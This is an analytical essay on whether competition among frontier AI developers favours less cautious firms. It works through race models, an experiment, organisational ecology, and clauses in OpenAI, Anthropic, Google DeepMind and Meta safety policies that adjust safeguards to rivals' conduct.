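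Suppose five developers can each release a similar unsafe model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. Adding developers increases the danger even if the new ones are as careful as the existing ones.

Real developers' judgements are unlikely to be independent, since they use similar tests and read the same research. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, and the other half they judge independently. The chance that at least one releases the model is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 41%, or 25%, compared with 10% if they always agreed. But correlation also makes it more likely that all five are wrong together, with no dissenting developer to warn the others. The chance of that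 rises from 1 in 100,000 under independence to about 5% in the half-and-half case.

If several developers used the same risk threshold, the one with the most optimistic safety estimate would release first. When five equally informed developers estimate how safe a model is, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the most optimistic estimate is expected to be about 1.16 standard deviations above the average. For example, if the true chance of a serious accident is 5% and the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the most optimistic developer would typically put the risk at about 2.7%, roughly half the true figure. The gap grows to 1.54 standard deviations with ten developers and shrinks to 0.56 with two. It also shrinks when errors are correlated, falling to 0.82 for five developers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another.

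This becomes a selection effect only if the first developer to release also grows faster and the same developer tends to be the most optimistic each time. If errors were independent from one model to the next, the chance of the same developer being the most optimistic three times in a row would be 1 in 25. But errors could persist if they come from a founder's general outlook or from a testing method that misses the same dangers every time.

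### Who founds and joins AI companies

Selection for optimism could begin before a company releases anything, when people decide whether to work on frontier AI. Some qualified people presumably decline because they think the work is too dangerous. If only the more optimistic half of a normally distributed pool were willing to join, the average recruit would be 0.8 standard deviations more optimistic than the pool's average. If only the most optimistic tenth were willing, the average recruit would be about 1.75 standard deviations more optimistic. Founders could be more strongly selected than staff, because founding a company may require more confidence than joining one.

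Evidence about business leaders in general makes it somewhat plausible that winners are more willing to take risks. *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (2025) cites an estimate by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate that about 40% of chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, are overconfident. But this doesn't show that contests for promotion favour overconfident people, because there is no comparable figure given for the managers who lost. The estimate also covers the heads of established companies, most of whom have nothing to do with building AI.

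To find out whether AI founders and staff are more willing to take risks, researchers would have to survey them about the risks of particular models and put the same questions to equally qualified people who had turned such jobs down. Comparing staff with the public would not be enough, because staff who were more optimistic might simply know more about the technology. Selection may also work in the opposite direction. Some people join an AI company because they fear the technology and want a say in how it develops, and a company that recruits many of them could end up more cautious than the pool it hires from. The mix would change again as employees left.

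### Failure and luck

Bold firms also fail more often. Suppose an industry starts with hundreds of bold firms and as many careful ones, all the same size. Each bold firm grows 20% a year relative to a careful one but has a 10% chance each year of going bankrupt. After ten years, only 35% of the bold firms survive, but each is 6.2 times as large as a careful firm, and together they hold about 68% of the business.

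If the industry instead began with one bold firm and one careful one, there would be a 65% chance that the bold firm went bankrupt and left the careful one with the whole market, and a 35% chance that the bold firm survived and held 86% of it. Firms of each kind have the same growth and risk of failure in both industries, but only the large industry has enough bold firms that some are almost certain to survive. If the yearly chance of bankruptcy were above one in six, bold firms would lose market share in the large industry too.

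Failure limits boldness only if it removes the firm that took the risk. An investor or a government might rescue a developer after an accident. A serious enough accident could also harm careful developers, for example if the public stopped trusting AI products or a government halted all large training runs. Careful firms would then gain little from having been careful.

With so few developers, luck can easily hide the effect of any trait. If two of five developers are bold, one of those two will finish first 40% of the time by chance alone. With the strategies in the table at the start, one of them would finish first 56% of the time. It would take about sixty separate contests to tell these rates apart by the usual statistical standards, and AI has had at most a few.

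Repeated selection doesn't necessarily make the survivors' qualities clearer. Liu and Tsay describe March's 1977 argument about managers who pass through several rounds of promotion. Each round removes the least skilled, so those who remain are all very good and nearly equal, and luck decides among them. March's data on Wisconsin school superintendents largely fitted this. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show in *When More Selection is Worse* that the survivors' average skill can even fall after an initial rise, in a model where skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

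Early luck can also protect a firm later. Young firms tend to fail more often than old ones, and Liu and Tsay point out that a random walk produces this pattern even if firms learn nothing from experience. Firms that suffer early losses close, while those with early gains build up reserves that keep them further from bankruptcy. An AI developer that took a large risk early on and was lucky could be secure for the same reason, and its managers would still be making decisions long afterward.

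## What do mathematical models of AI races predict?

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals trade safety against their chance of being first or strongest. Unlike the players in Dekel and Scotchmer's contests, these rivals can respond to one another. Economists usually solve a race model by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change unless the others changed too. Since the players choose how careful to be, race models mostly describe incentive effects, but a few also show what kind of player wins.

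### When only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers on AI races routinely cite. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, which is so powerful that nothing built afterwards matters. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

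A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

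The winner's safety level depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. Cutting safety by a small δ raises a team's chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds δ to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions.

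If capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. When the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it could expect at most s − Δ from winning. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader sets s at Δ/e. At e = 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Shleifer's argument similarly implies that a firm well ahead of its rivals can afford to behave better.

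The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. In this example, it is more likely with five teams than with two, whatever the teams know. With other parameter values, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. If ability matters a great deal and enmity is moderate (μ = 5 and e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

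The most capable team wins in all three cases. Where teams know only their own capability, the winner also takes at least as many precautions as any other team, because a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Competition makes the teams less careful, but it doesn't favour the least careful one. Similarly, a developer with better staff and more chips might be both the most cautious and the most successful. The industry could then become less cautious overall even though selection favoured cautious developers.

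### The least cautious player sets the common level

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that any player can cause the catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Each of N players chooses x, how loosely it restricts its technology. If any player's x reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers the catastrophe. Otherwise, player i wins with probability xᵢ^α divided by the sum of all the players' x^α. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it loses the contest and π if it wins, where π can differ between players.

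The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest player, so a player that is stricter than its loosest rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anybody safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match, and all players end up at the same level, even if some care much more than others about avoiding a catastrophe. The player that values winning most is the most tempted to loosen further, so a level can last only if that player is content with it, whatever the others prefer. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, one mistaken developer acts while the rest hold back.

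For a level x\* short of complete recklessness to last, it must satisfy

(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε(x\*)

- N is the number of players.
- π is the value of winning to the player that values it most, as a multiple of the loss from a catastrophe. At π = 0.5, winning is worth half of what that player would lose.
- α is how decisive a technological advantage is. At α = 0 strength has no effect on who wins, and at very high values the strongest player almost certainly wins.
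- ε(x\*) is the survival elasticity, the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when x rises by 1% from x\*.

The left side represents the temptation to loosen a little, and the right side represents the danger of doing so. In Polborn's example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to x. With π = 0.5 and α = 1, the lowest risk players can sustain is as follows.

| Players | Left side of the condition | Chance of catastrophe |
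|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.095 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.043 | 4.1% |

Two rivals are therefore the worst case. With two rivals and α = 10, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, even though each values winning only half as much as what it stands to lose. If α is high enough, the players cannot sustain any restraint, however little they value the prize.

These are the best possible outcomes, and the players may do worse. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a player whose rivals have no restrictions gains nothing by adopting some. The condition also ensures only that no player can gain by changing its restrictions slightly. With ten players and α = 10, a risk of 30% meets the condition, but a player could then gain by loosening its restrictions by a fifth. The lowest equilibrium risk is about 39%.

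In Polborn's basic model, all the players behave alike, so competition can't select among them by conduct, but the risk depends heavily on who takes part. With two players who both have π = 0.2 and α = 1, the lowest sustainable risk is 4.3%. If a newcomer with π = 0.8 replaces one of them, the risk rises to 12.5%, and the remaining careful player becomes as lax as the newcomer. An outsider comparing the two would see no difference and might wrongly conclude that it didn't matter who ran either.

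Polborn also considers a version in which x is a costly investment instead of a free choice. Players who value winning much less than the keenest player may then invest less, which lowers their chance of winning. If one of two players invests twice as much as the other, it has a two-thirds chance of winning when α = 1 and an 89% chance when α = 3. Polborn notes that these chances can also represent shares of the total benefit, so in this version competition does give more to the player that is keener to win.

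### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A year earlier, Polborn had found the opposite, that adding rivals beyond two reduces recklessness.

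Polborn's 2025 model has no such budget. Restrictions have no direct cost, so splitting the industry into more firms doesn't take money away from safety. The models also differ in how a player's recklessness affects that player, and this is easiest to see in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

When the teams in the model know nothing about capabilities, having more rivals gives each team a stronger incentive to cut safety. The gain from a small cut is the same however many rivals there are, but the added risk that the team itself causes a disaster shrinks, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. A cut of one percentage point adds half a point to that risk with two teams and a tenth of a point with ten.

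In Polborn's model, the gain shrinks as the number of players, N, grows. The factor (N − 1)/N² falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.09 with ten, because overtaking one rival is worth less when eight others remain. But the main downside stays the same, because a player that triggers a catastrophe suffers its full harm no matter how many others suffer too.

This depends on the loss from a catastrophe being greater than the gain from winning. Polborn assumes that π is at most 1 and considers this a mild assumption, since few people would accept an even chance of victory or extinction. The assumption is stronger for a lesser disaster. The founders of a start-up, for example, might value leading the industry at five times what they would lose if an accident bankrupted them. At π = 5 and α = 1, the left side of the condition is 0.36 for two players and 0.42 for three or four, so two is no longer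 the worst number of players.

Each set of assumptions fits the AI industry only partly. Several developers sell powerful models at the same time and any of them could cause an accident, as Polborn assumes. But safety testing uses staff and computing power that could otherwise speed up the next model, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, also claims that each additional firm makes the race worse, but this adds little support because the paper is an unreviewed, incomplete draft whose main model has only two firms. Theory alone can't settle whether having fewer frontier developers would be safer.

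### Racing towards a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, firms expect to benefit from someone reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

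Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 1. Otherwise, the winner gains 1. With two equally matched firms, each expects to gain 0.8/2 − 0.2 = 0.2. With ten, each expects 0.8/10 − 0.2 = −0.12, a loss. But a firm that dropped out while the other nine carried on would expect to lose 0.2, so it stays in. The critical size in this example is four firms, where the expected gain is zero. In a larger race, an executive could sincerely warn that AGI is a bad bet and still work to build it.

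*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the timing of deployment, goes further and concludes that making the catastrophe larger doesn't deter anyone. The same catastrophe enters every rival's payoff whoever deploys first, so it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. In Polborn's model, by contrast, doubling the loss from a catastrophe halves π, which lowers the two-player risk in the table from 9.1% to 5.3%.

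These results conflict because a player in Polborn's model who loosens its restrictions adds to the danger it faces. If a rival would create the same danger anyway, holding back does not make the player safer. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and they race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high. So whether fear slows a developer may depend less on how bad it thinks an accident would be than on whether it thinks its own restraint would prevent one.

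### Releasing now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) look more directly at release caution in *AI Safety and Competition*. Two firms each have a product that might be unsafe. In the first of two periods, a firm can release its product or run a beta test, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the product is safe. An early release shows for certain whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe product in the second period. A firm that releases in the first period gets a larger market share than a rival that releases in the second.

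Choi and colleagues compare when two competing firms release a technology with the timing that would maximise their joint profit. Competition can make the firms release too early, because each wants the larger share, or wait too long, because each hopes the other will release first and find out whether the technology is safe. For a given first-mover advantage, firms rush when the technology is likely to be safe and wait for each other when the danger is greater. When the danger is greater still, neither firm would release in the first period even if they coordinated.

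Rushing is more likely when the two products have similar faults. A larger market share is worth having only if the rival's product is also safe enough to compete. If each product has an 80% chance of being safe and the risks are independent, both are safe 64% of the time. If the products share all their faults, both are safe 80% of the time, so being first is worth more. This may apply to frontier developers, whose models rely on similar methods. In some cases, both firms would be content to wait, but each rushes because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this to fear of missing out.

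The two firms start out alike, so the model doesn't predict that a reckless kind of firm will take over. But releasing early can still lead to influence in the model, because the firm that goes first ends up larger. Choi and colleagues assume this advantage, arguing that users supply data that improves the product and that switching to another product is costly, but their model can't show how large the advantage is in practice.

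### Leaders and laggards

The first mover in one race may be behind in the next. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing over a dangerous technology. Each state's technical knowledge grows at random, so the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, use a safer but weaker version of the technology, or use a stronger version that it understands less well. Using the stronger version makes the state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

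In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that is far behind doesn't cut corners on safety, because it would have little chance of winning even if it did. A laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't cut corners either. In both cases, the danger rises if the laggard catches up. But a hostile laggard that is fairly close behind will cut corners to get ahead, and the danger then falls if it catches up by other means. They compare this laggard to a runner who can win only by cheating. A closer race can therefore be safer or more dangerous, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead always means less safety when capabilities are public.

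In some models, making a technology safer can also increase the total risk. If a risky version becomes a little less dangerous, a state that had been using a milder version may switch to it. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, and it disappears sooner between bitter enemies because they were already willing to use the risky version.

### When safe and unsafe players change in number

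*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 players whose mix of strategies changes over time, because players tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own. Players meet in pairs and race through multiple rounds to a large prize. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

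In one version of the model, the prize is 10,000 and safe players need 100 rounds to reach it. The prize is therefore worth 100 per round, and the small payments along the way hardly matter. If playing unsafe in every round carries a 60% risk of a setback, players earn roughly the following fractions of that 100 per round.

| Strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
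| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In a simple model of an AI race, two safe players split a prize of 1, so each gets 0.5. An unsafe player beats a safe one and finishes 1.5 times as fast, but keeps its winnings only 40% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.6 and the safe player gets nothing. Two unsafe players get 0.3 each. All players would be better off if everyone were safe, but being unsafe pays more against either kind of rival, so the population becomes unsafe.

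At this speed advantage, the players do better if everyone develops safely whenever the risk of a setback is above 33%, but safe strategies spread only when it is above 78%. Between the two figures, competition leads to unsafe development that leaves the players worse off than if everyone had been safe. Below 33%, unsafe development is both more common and better for the players.

The result depends on the prize being close. If reaching it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, compared with a regular benefit of 4. Safe strategies then do well as long as unsafe players face enough risk of a setback or of getting caught.

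This kind of model could show influence passing to less careful developers, but its equations would be the same whether unsafe firms outgrew safe ones or safe firms copied unsafe ones. Han and colleagues describe copying, so their result is evidence about how firms behave more than about who makes the decisions.

### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them as competing companies and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone further by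 the end received 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied shared the prize.

A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants were no less likely to choose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

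The rules may explain the first result. If a rival plays Safe throughout a nine-round race, a player can win the full 100 instead of sharing it by making a single Unsafe move. Even in the harshest version, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback. The expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 if both players always play Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. But this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis took first-round choices into account. Among players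 who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns, which came from exploratory analysis, don't show what caused each choice. The rules guaranteed that race winners had chosen Unsafe more often than losers, because each Unsafe move added an extra half step. This difference therefore isn't evidence that recklessness succeeds in business.

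### What the models leave out

Every model here treats a company or a state as a single player with fixed goals, so none includes a safety team losing an argument to a sales team or an investor replacing the chief executive. Most assume that precautions always reduce a player's chance of winning, so they leave out customers who pay more for a thoroughly tested product. This is equivalent to setting v, the extra profit from visible care, to zero in the inequality for when haste is profitable.

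Most of the models also cover only one race, so they leave out whether the winner starts the next one with more chips and better staff. Adding this to Polborn's formula for winning makes a large difference. Suppose two companies are equal in size, α = 1, and one always works with restrictions 10% looser than the other's. If the chance of winning is read as a share of influence, the looser company has 52% after one race. If each company's strength in the next race is its share multiplied by its x, the looser company has 72% after ten races. If customers instead favoured the stricter company by the same 10% each time, the stricter company would end up with the 72%.

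## Why do organisations that compete come to resemble one another?

In most race models, the players become alike by responding to one another. If one loosens its restrictions, the rest follow. But an industry can also become more uniform because the organisations that differ from the rest close down. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, Hannan and Freeman (1977) proposed selection as an alternative to the dominant view in organisational sociology, that organisations adapt to their surroundings. On their account, an industry changes mainly because new organisations start and old ones close.

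In organisational ecology, a population is a set of organisations that share a form and depend on the same resources, such as the newspapers of one country. Each form's niche is the range of conditions in which it can survive. When two forms need the same customers and money, the one that uses them less well tends to disappear, so competition makes organisations within a niche alike. Separate niches can still support different forms. Hospitals that want thoroughly tested software and teenagers who want a free chatbot might sustain two AI companies, one much more careful than the other. But if both companies buy chips from the same supplier and hire from the same small pool of researchers, their niches overlap, and the one with less revenue may not be able to compete.

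### Why reliable organisations are slow to change

Selection matters most if organisations can't easily change themselves, because otherwise they would adapt before selection could remove them. In 1977 Hannan and Freeman assumed this resistance to change, known as structural inertia. Companies have money tied up in equipment and training, departments defend their budgets, and leaders learn only part of what is happening around them. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that selection itself produces inertia.

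Their argument starts from two strengths that *Organizational Ecology*, a university teaching text, says organisations have over loose groups of people: reliability and accountability. A reliable organisation delivers on time and at a predictable quality. An accountable one can document and reconstruct how it made a decision. Customers, investors and courts value both, so organisations that have them are more likely to survive. But an organisation has them only if it works today much as it did yesterday, and the routines that make this possible also make the organisation hard to change.

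Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the theory as a causal chain. Age, size and standardised routines make an organisation's structure more stable. Stability leads to inertia, which makes the organisation less likely to attempt a change to its core, including its goals, lines of authority and main technology. An organisation that does attempt such a change is more likely to fail, because staff have to learn new routines while the old ones stop working. Tests of this last step have given mixed results.

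Suppose half the firms in an industry never reorganise and the other half reorganise every year. The steady firms have a 5% chance of failing each year and the reorganisers have a 15% chance. After ten years, 60% of the steady firms and 20% of the reorganisers survive, so steady firms make up 75% of the industry even though no firm has become more rigid. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, derived a general result of this kind: in a population with no newcomers, median inertia rises over time. This holds only if rigid firms are less likely to fail. If outdated products raised the steady firms' yearly risk of failure to 20%, the reorganisers would make up 65% of the survivors.

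A company can release products quickly and still be slow to reorganise, so inertia is largely compatible with the idea that markets favour speed. A developer might release a model every few months by following the same routine for training, testing and launch, yet find it very hard to adopt a different routine. Inertia can therefore preserve a hasty routine as well as a careful one. This is one reason to expect differences in caution among developers to last, as they must for selection to act on them.

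The rest of the conflict depends on the age of the market. When a market is new, no company has a long record of reliability, so those that start quickly can do well. As the market fills up, reliability and low costs matter more. In 1980, Jack Brittain and John Freeman described a similar pattern among semiconductor manufacturers. By analogy, AI customers might reward speed now and reliability later, but we can't use the theory to predict when that change would come. Each new generation of models could also return the advantage to whichever company moves first.

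### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Hannan and Freeman wanted to explain why there are so many kinds of organisation, whereas DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations are so similar. They used the word isomorphism for the process by which organisations in one field grow alike in form and practice. They thought the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as its main cause, and they described three ways it happens.

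Coercive isomorphism occurs when organisations become alike because of laws or pressure from organisations they depend on. For example, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company still uses its older Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's view of the risks hasn't necessarily changed, but it now describes its practices in terms that regulators chose.

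Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. Nobody knows the best way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, so developers borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its internal reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing which risks to track. In this case a developer copied precautions, but firms that imitate a leader, as Alchian describes, might just as easily copy its haste.

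Normative isomorphism comes from shared training and professional standards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a free template for a developer's safety framework, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code and partly on its own comparison of existing policies (METR, 2025). A specialist who drafts a policy from this template will therefore reproduce much of what other developers already do, even if no executive has decided to copy a rival.

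METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety policies. These policies spread among existing companies, so selection isn't needed to explain why they are similar. But similar documents don't guarantee similar conduct. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt structures that outsiders approve of while their daily work changes little. Two developers could publish the same test for dangerous capabilities and still differ by months in how long they delay a model's release.

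### What safety policies allow when rivals are less careful

Safety policies are the best public record of how competition affects developers' promises, because companies publish both the policies and their revisions. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all took account of other developers' actions in their policies, though in different ways.

OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that type of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when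 OpenAI published it.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and three developers scored 8 when a fourth released a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. If the three all had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to just above 3, but no lower. The clause lets developers weaken their safeguards only after a less cautious rival has released a dangerous model. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous, because one more weakly protected model then adds less to the total. In Polborn's model, the least cautious player also sets the common level, but the other players match it, whereas OpenAI promises to stay above it.

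Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that this requirement applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

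Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that case themselves, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one competitor that can't make that case. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, which it described as mostly a clarification, and the July version keeps that wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later that year.

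Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes rivals' behaviour part of ordinary risk assessment. When the company considers releasing a model that people could misuse, it looks at the protections on comparable public models. If those are weak, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company doesn't have to disclose that a rival's weak protections affected its decision, or keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. For models that could automate AI research, the framework doesn't list rivals' protections as a consideration for deployment. But for both kinds of model, the company may accept security that matches what others use for similar models.

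Meta's clause is the loosest match. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* requires staff to compare each new model with a "reference class" that includes outside models, and allows the company to re-evaluate its protections "as frontier risks and industry practices evolve", which could mean raising or lowering them. Meta may even have moved away from relying on comparisons with rivals. Its first framework, in 2025, reserved the highest risk rating for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so an equally capable rival model could have been a reason for a lower rating. In the current version, the test is only whether Meta's model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

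These clauses are incentive effects, since the same companies have changed their own rules or left room to relax them. The clauses aren't necessarily cynical, because if a dangerous capability is already available to everyone, one company's restriction may protect few people and still deprive its customers of something useful. Little evidence suggests that the companies copied the clauses from one another. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" a year before Anthropic used nearly the same phrase for catastrophic risk in general, but the term is standard in economics, and companies facing the same problem could easily arrive at it separately.

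Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy, however, were about selection. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to study safety. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. So the prospect of losing influence was enough for Anthropic to change the policy, although it conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

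Selection is harder to observe when a careful developer relaxes its rules before it loses ground. The developer may never shrink, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that keeping the rules would not have hurt it. Anthropic's forecast could be mistaken, and a company has an interest in believing that its continued success is good for safety.

### The start-ups that larger companies absorbed in 2024

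Within six months of each other, three AI start-ups came close to what organisational ecologists call death. In each case, a much larger company hired the start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the whole firm.

Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of their colleagues from Inflection in March 2024. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before and made a chatbot called Pi. What remained of the company turned to selling AI to businesses. Its exit from consumer chatbots probably had more to do with scale than caution. Pi had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and the company was paying for a very large computing cluster. Inflection had signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments in 2023, but so had Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

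Cost is the most direct explanation for Adept's decision to stop pursuing general-purpose models. The company had wanted to build both these models and software agents for offices. When Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues in June 2024, Adept said that pursuing both would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for the models. It chose to keep working on agents.

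Character.AI had millions of users, but training its own models was expensive. When Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in August 2024, Character.AI announced that it would make more use of other companies' models. In this case, a hasty firm lost to a more careful one. Shazeer and De Freitas had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built.

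The high cost of training frontier models could explain all three exits by itself. Three cases are too few to rule out that caution also played a part, since a slower launch might have left any of these companies with less revenue. The exits moved decisions to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and would have done so however careful the start-ups were.

Counting surviving companies isn't enough to tell which people gain influence over AI. Character.AI stopped competing to build the most capable models, but Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI products. Their start-ups lost out to competitors, yet both men arguably gained influence. If leaders keep their attitudes to risk when they move, a hasty leader can gain power after their hasty company drops out, and so can a careful leader of a careful company.

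### Can leaders choose their environment?

John Child had raised the main objection to this kind of theory in 1972, in *Organizational Structure, Environment and Performance*. He argued that the people who control an organisation have "strategic choice". They decide which markets to enter, how much profit is enough and how to organise the work. Leaders of large organisations can also change the conditions they face, so an environment that a company helped to make can't be treated as an outside force that selects it.

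AI safety policies are an example. GovAI describes developers' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and for the EU AI Act. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023, and the laws that followed require large developers to publish similar frameworks. These laws made companies more alike through coercion, but partly by spreading a practice that a few of them had already chosen. Anthropic still lists setting an example and lobbying among the ways it hopes to get its industry-wide recommendations adopted.

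Leaders have also changed things that should stay fixed according to the theory. OpenAI has restructured itself as a company, and Anthropic gave up a central promise less than three years after making it. Hannan and Freeman expected young organisations to be less rigid than old ones, and a written policy may be easier to change than the habits of the staff who apply it, so these cases don't decisively refute the theory. But they do suggest that inertia alone won't keep a developer as careful as it is now.

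There are also too few frontier developers to suit a theory built on rates of founding and closure. Organisational ecologists usually study hundreds or thousands of organisations, such as newspapers, breweries or trade unions. If each of five developers had a 10% chance of closing each year, there would be a 21% chance that none closed in three years. If the risk were 5%, the chance would be 46%. We could therefore learn little from three years without a closure about how harsh the competition was, let alone whether it favoured hasty developers.

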